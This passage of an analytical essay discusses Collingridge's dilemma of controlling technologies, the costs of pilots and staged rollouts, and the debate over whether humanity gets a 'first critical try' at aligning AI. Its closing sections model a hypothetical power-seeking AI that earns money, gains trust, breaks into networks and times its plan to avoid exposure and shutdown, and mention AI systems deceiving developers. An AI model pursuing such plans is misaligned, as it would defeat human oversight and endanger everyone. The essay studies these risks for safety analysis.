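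Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, came into use in refrigerators around 1930. By the time chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, whole industries relied on them. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and the ozone layer is still recovering. The limits came late but worked, partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes.

Collingridge favoured alternatives to better prediction. Those that Genus and Stirling list in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error and preventing any one of them from becoming too entrenched. He preferred many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. If a country builds a hundred small power stations instead of two enormous ones, it can change the design of later stations rather than live with its first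 choice for decades.

Genus and Stirling add that people can avoid some big mistakes by studying similar past decisions, even before they understand the new technology. They also complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with his remedies, and say too little about power. The neglect of power matters because a company that profits from a technology may want it to become hard to change.

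### What it costs to keep correction possible

Decision-makers can often regain some ability to correct mistakes, for example by running a pilot project at a scale where failure is survivable. But a pilot can miss rare faults and faults that appear only at full scale. If 300 trials produce no accident, we can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 accident-free trials.

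Staging means expanding step by step and waiting each time for the effects to appear. A product that starts with 1% of customers and doubles that share at each stage reaches everyone at the seventh expansion. If harm takes three months to show, the waits add up to 21 months. Most customers have to wait for much of that time, and some will go to a competitor.

Halving an epidemic's growth rate helps as much as halving the lag. If restrictions lengthened the doubling time from three days to six, cases would grow fivefold in 14 days instead of 25-fold, the same result as cutting the lag to seven days. But restrictions burden many people who would never have caught the disease, and faster detection requires more testing and produces false alarms. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people, 10,000 in every million tested would be told to isolate unnecessarily.

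Resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI, lets a society tolerate a longer lag. All these measures require giving something up even if nothing goes wrong. Those that work by giving society time to learn are worth at most the value of that learning, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

### Does humanity get a second try with AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares think steering cannot stand in for foresight with superintelligence, because a critical mistake would be irreversible and people would get only one chance. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people must align AI (make it pursue the aims they intend) on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. Developers can experiment with weaker systems first, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that those systems differ too much from a superintelligence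 for developers to learn enough from them.

Paul Christiano replied that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that the first critical try has to succeed with the much stronger claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano expects them to learn a lot. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, likewise objected that talk of a first critical try downplays what people can learn from the tries that aren't critical. Both also thought AI systems might start to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers some failures to study.

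*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* accepts that people will probably survive if they can see problems and fix them one at a time, and concludes that research should focus on the cases where they can't. This is a sensible way to choose research topics, but it doesn't show how likely those cases are.

The D-Day forecasts support both sides. Christiano is right that practice before the critical day can be extremely valuable, since without it Eisenhower might have trusted a five-day forecast. But the forecasters had earned their good record in easier conditions, and an invasion on 19 June would have failed despite it. So the dispute is mostly about how well lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones. Developers could measure this by using tests on each model to predict how the next one will behave, and counting how often they are wrong. Even a long run of correct predictions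 would not rule out a system that behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise.

### How long people take to notice

Long lags can make steering less effective. In the Medicare portal incident of 2026, the access took place in June, was discovered in August and was publicly disclosed in September. METR's figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 imply that the length of software task that leading models could complete doubled about every five months. At that rate, it grows by about a third in the two months between access and discovery, much more slowly than the epidemic grew. But an AI agent can take thousands of actions in two months, and some kinds of damage, such as the spread of malicious software, could grow much faster than the models improve.

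Later in September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. These proposals make sense as a response to lag, because embedded evaluators might notice a problem sooner and slower progress would leave more time to fix it. Suppose people need ten months to find and correct a dangerous flaw. If capability doubles every five months, AI systems will be four times as capable by the time the correction takes effect, compared with twice as capable if it doubles every ten months.

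Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A slowdown is harder to arrange because it delays the benefits of AI and gives an advantage to any developer who doesn't join. If nobody uses the extra months to find flaws, it also only postpones the first critical try.

### Would an AI get a second try?

An AI system that wanted power would face the same tests. Its early steps might include earning money, gaining people's trust or breaking into a computer network, and it could abandon many of these if they went badly. The worst plausible error is exposure, after which its developers might retrain it or switch it off. If a plan has 20 steps and each carries an independent 5% risk of exposure, the system has about a 36% chance of completing it without being exposed.

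A failed attempt can make the system's next attempt harder, even if it doesn't expose the system. A thermostat can try the same setting again tomorrow, but a network owner who notices a break-in will close the gap. Both sides learn from the attempt, and who benefits more depends partly on how long people take to notice and respond. If the system could complete its plan in a week, people who need two months to notice the first step would probably be too late to stop it. A plan that required factories or an army might take years, giving them many chances to respond.

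A superintelligence would probably get only one chance to defy governments openly. It could rehearse in simulation, but real people and rival AI systems might behave differently, just as a superintelligence might differ from the weaker models that developers test. It would therefore face a first critical try, as its developers do. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that it would avoid an open contest and make sure of winning before anyone noticed. To do that, it would need to know in advance what people would notice and how they would respond, with little chance to practise.

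The two sides' positions are still unequal. People have to stop every attempt, because a successful bid could end everyone else's chances, while a failed one may end only that system's. Suppose ten AI systems make a bid one after another, each with a 10% chance of success. If people learn nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one bid succeeds is 65%. If each failure teaches them enough to halve the next system's chance, that figure falls to about 19%. A failure helps them only if they detect it and correct the weakness before the next attempt.
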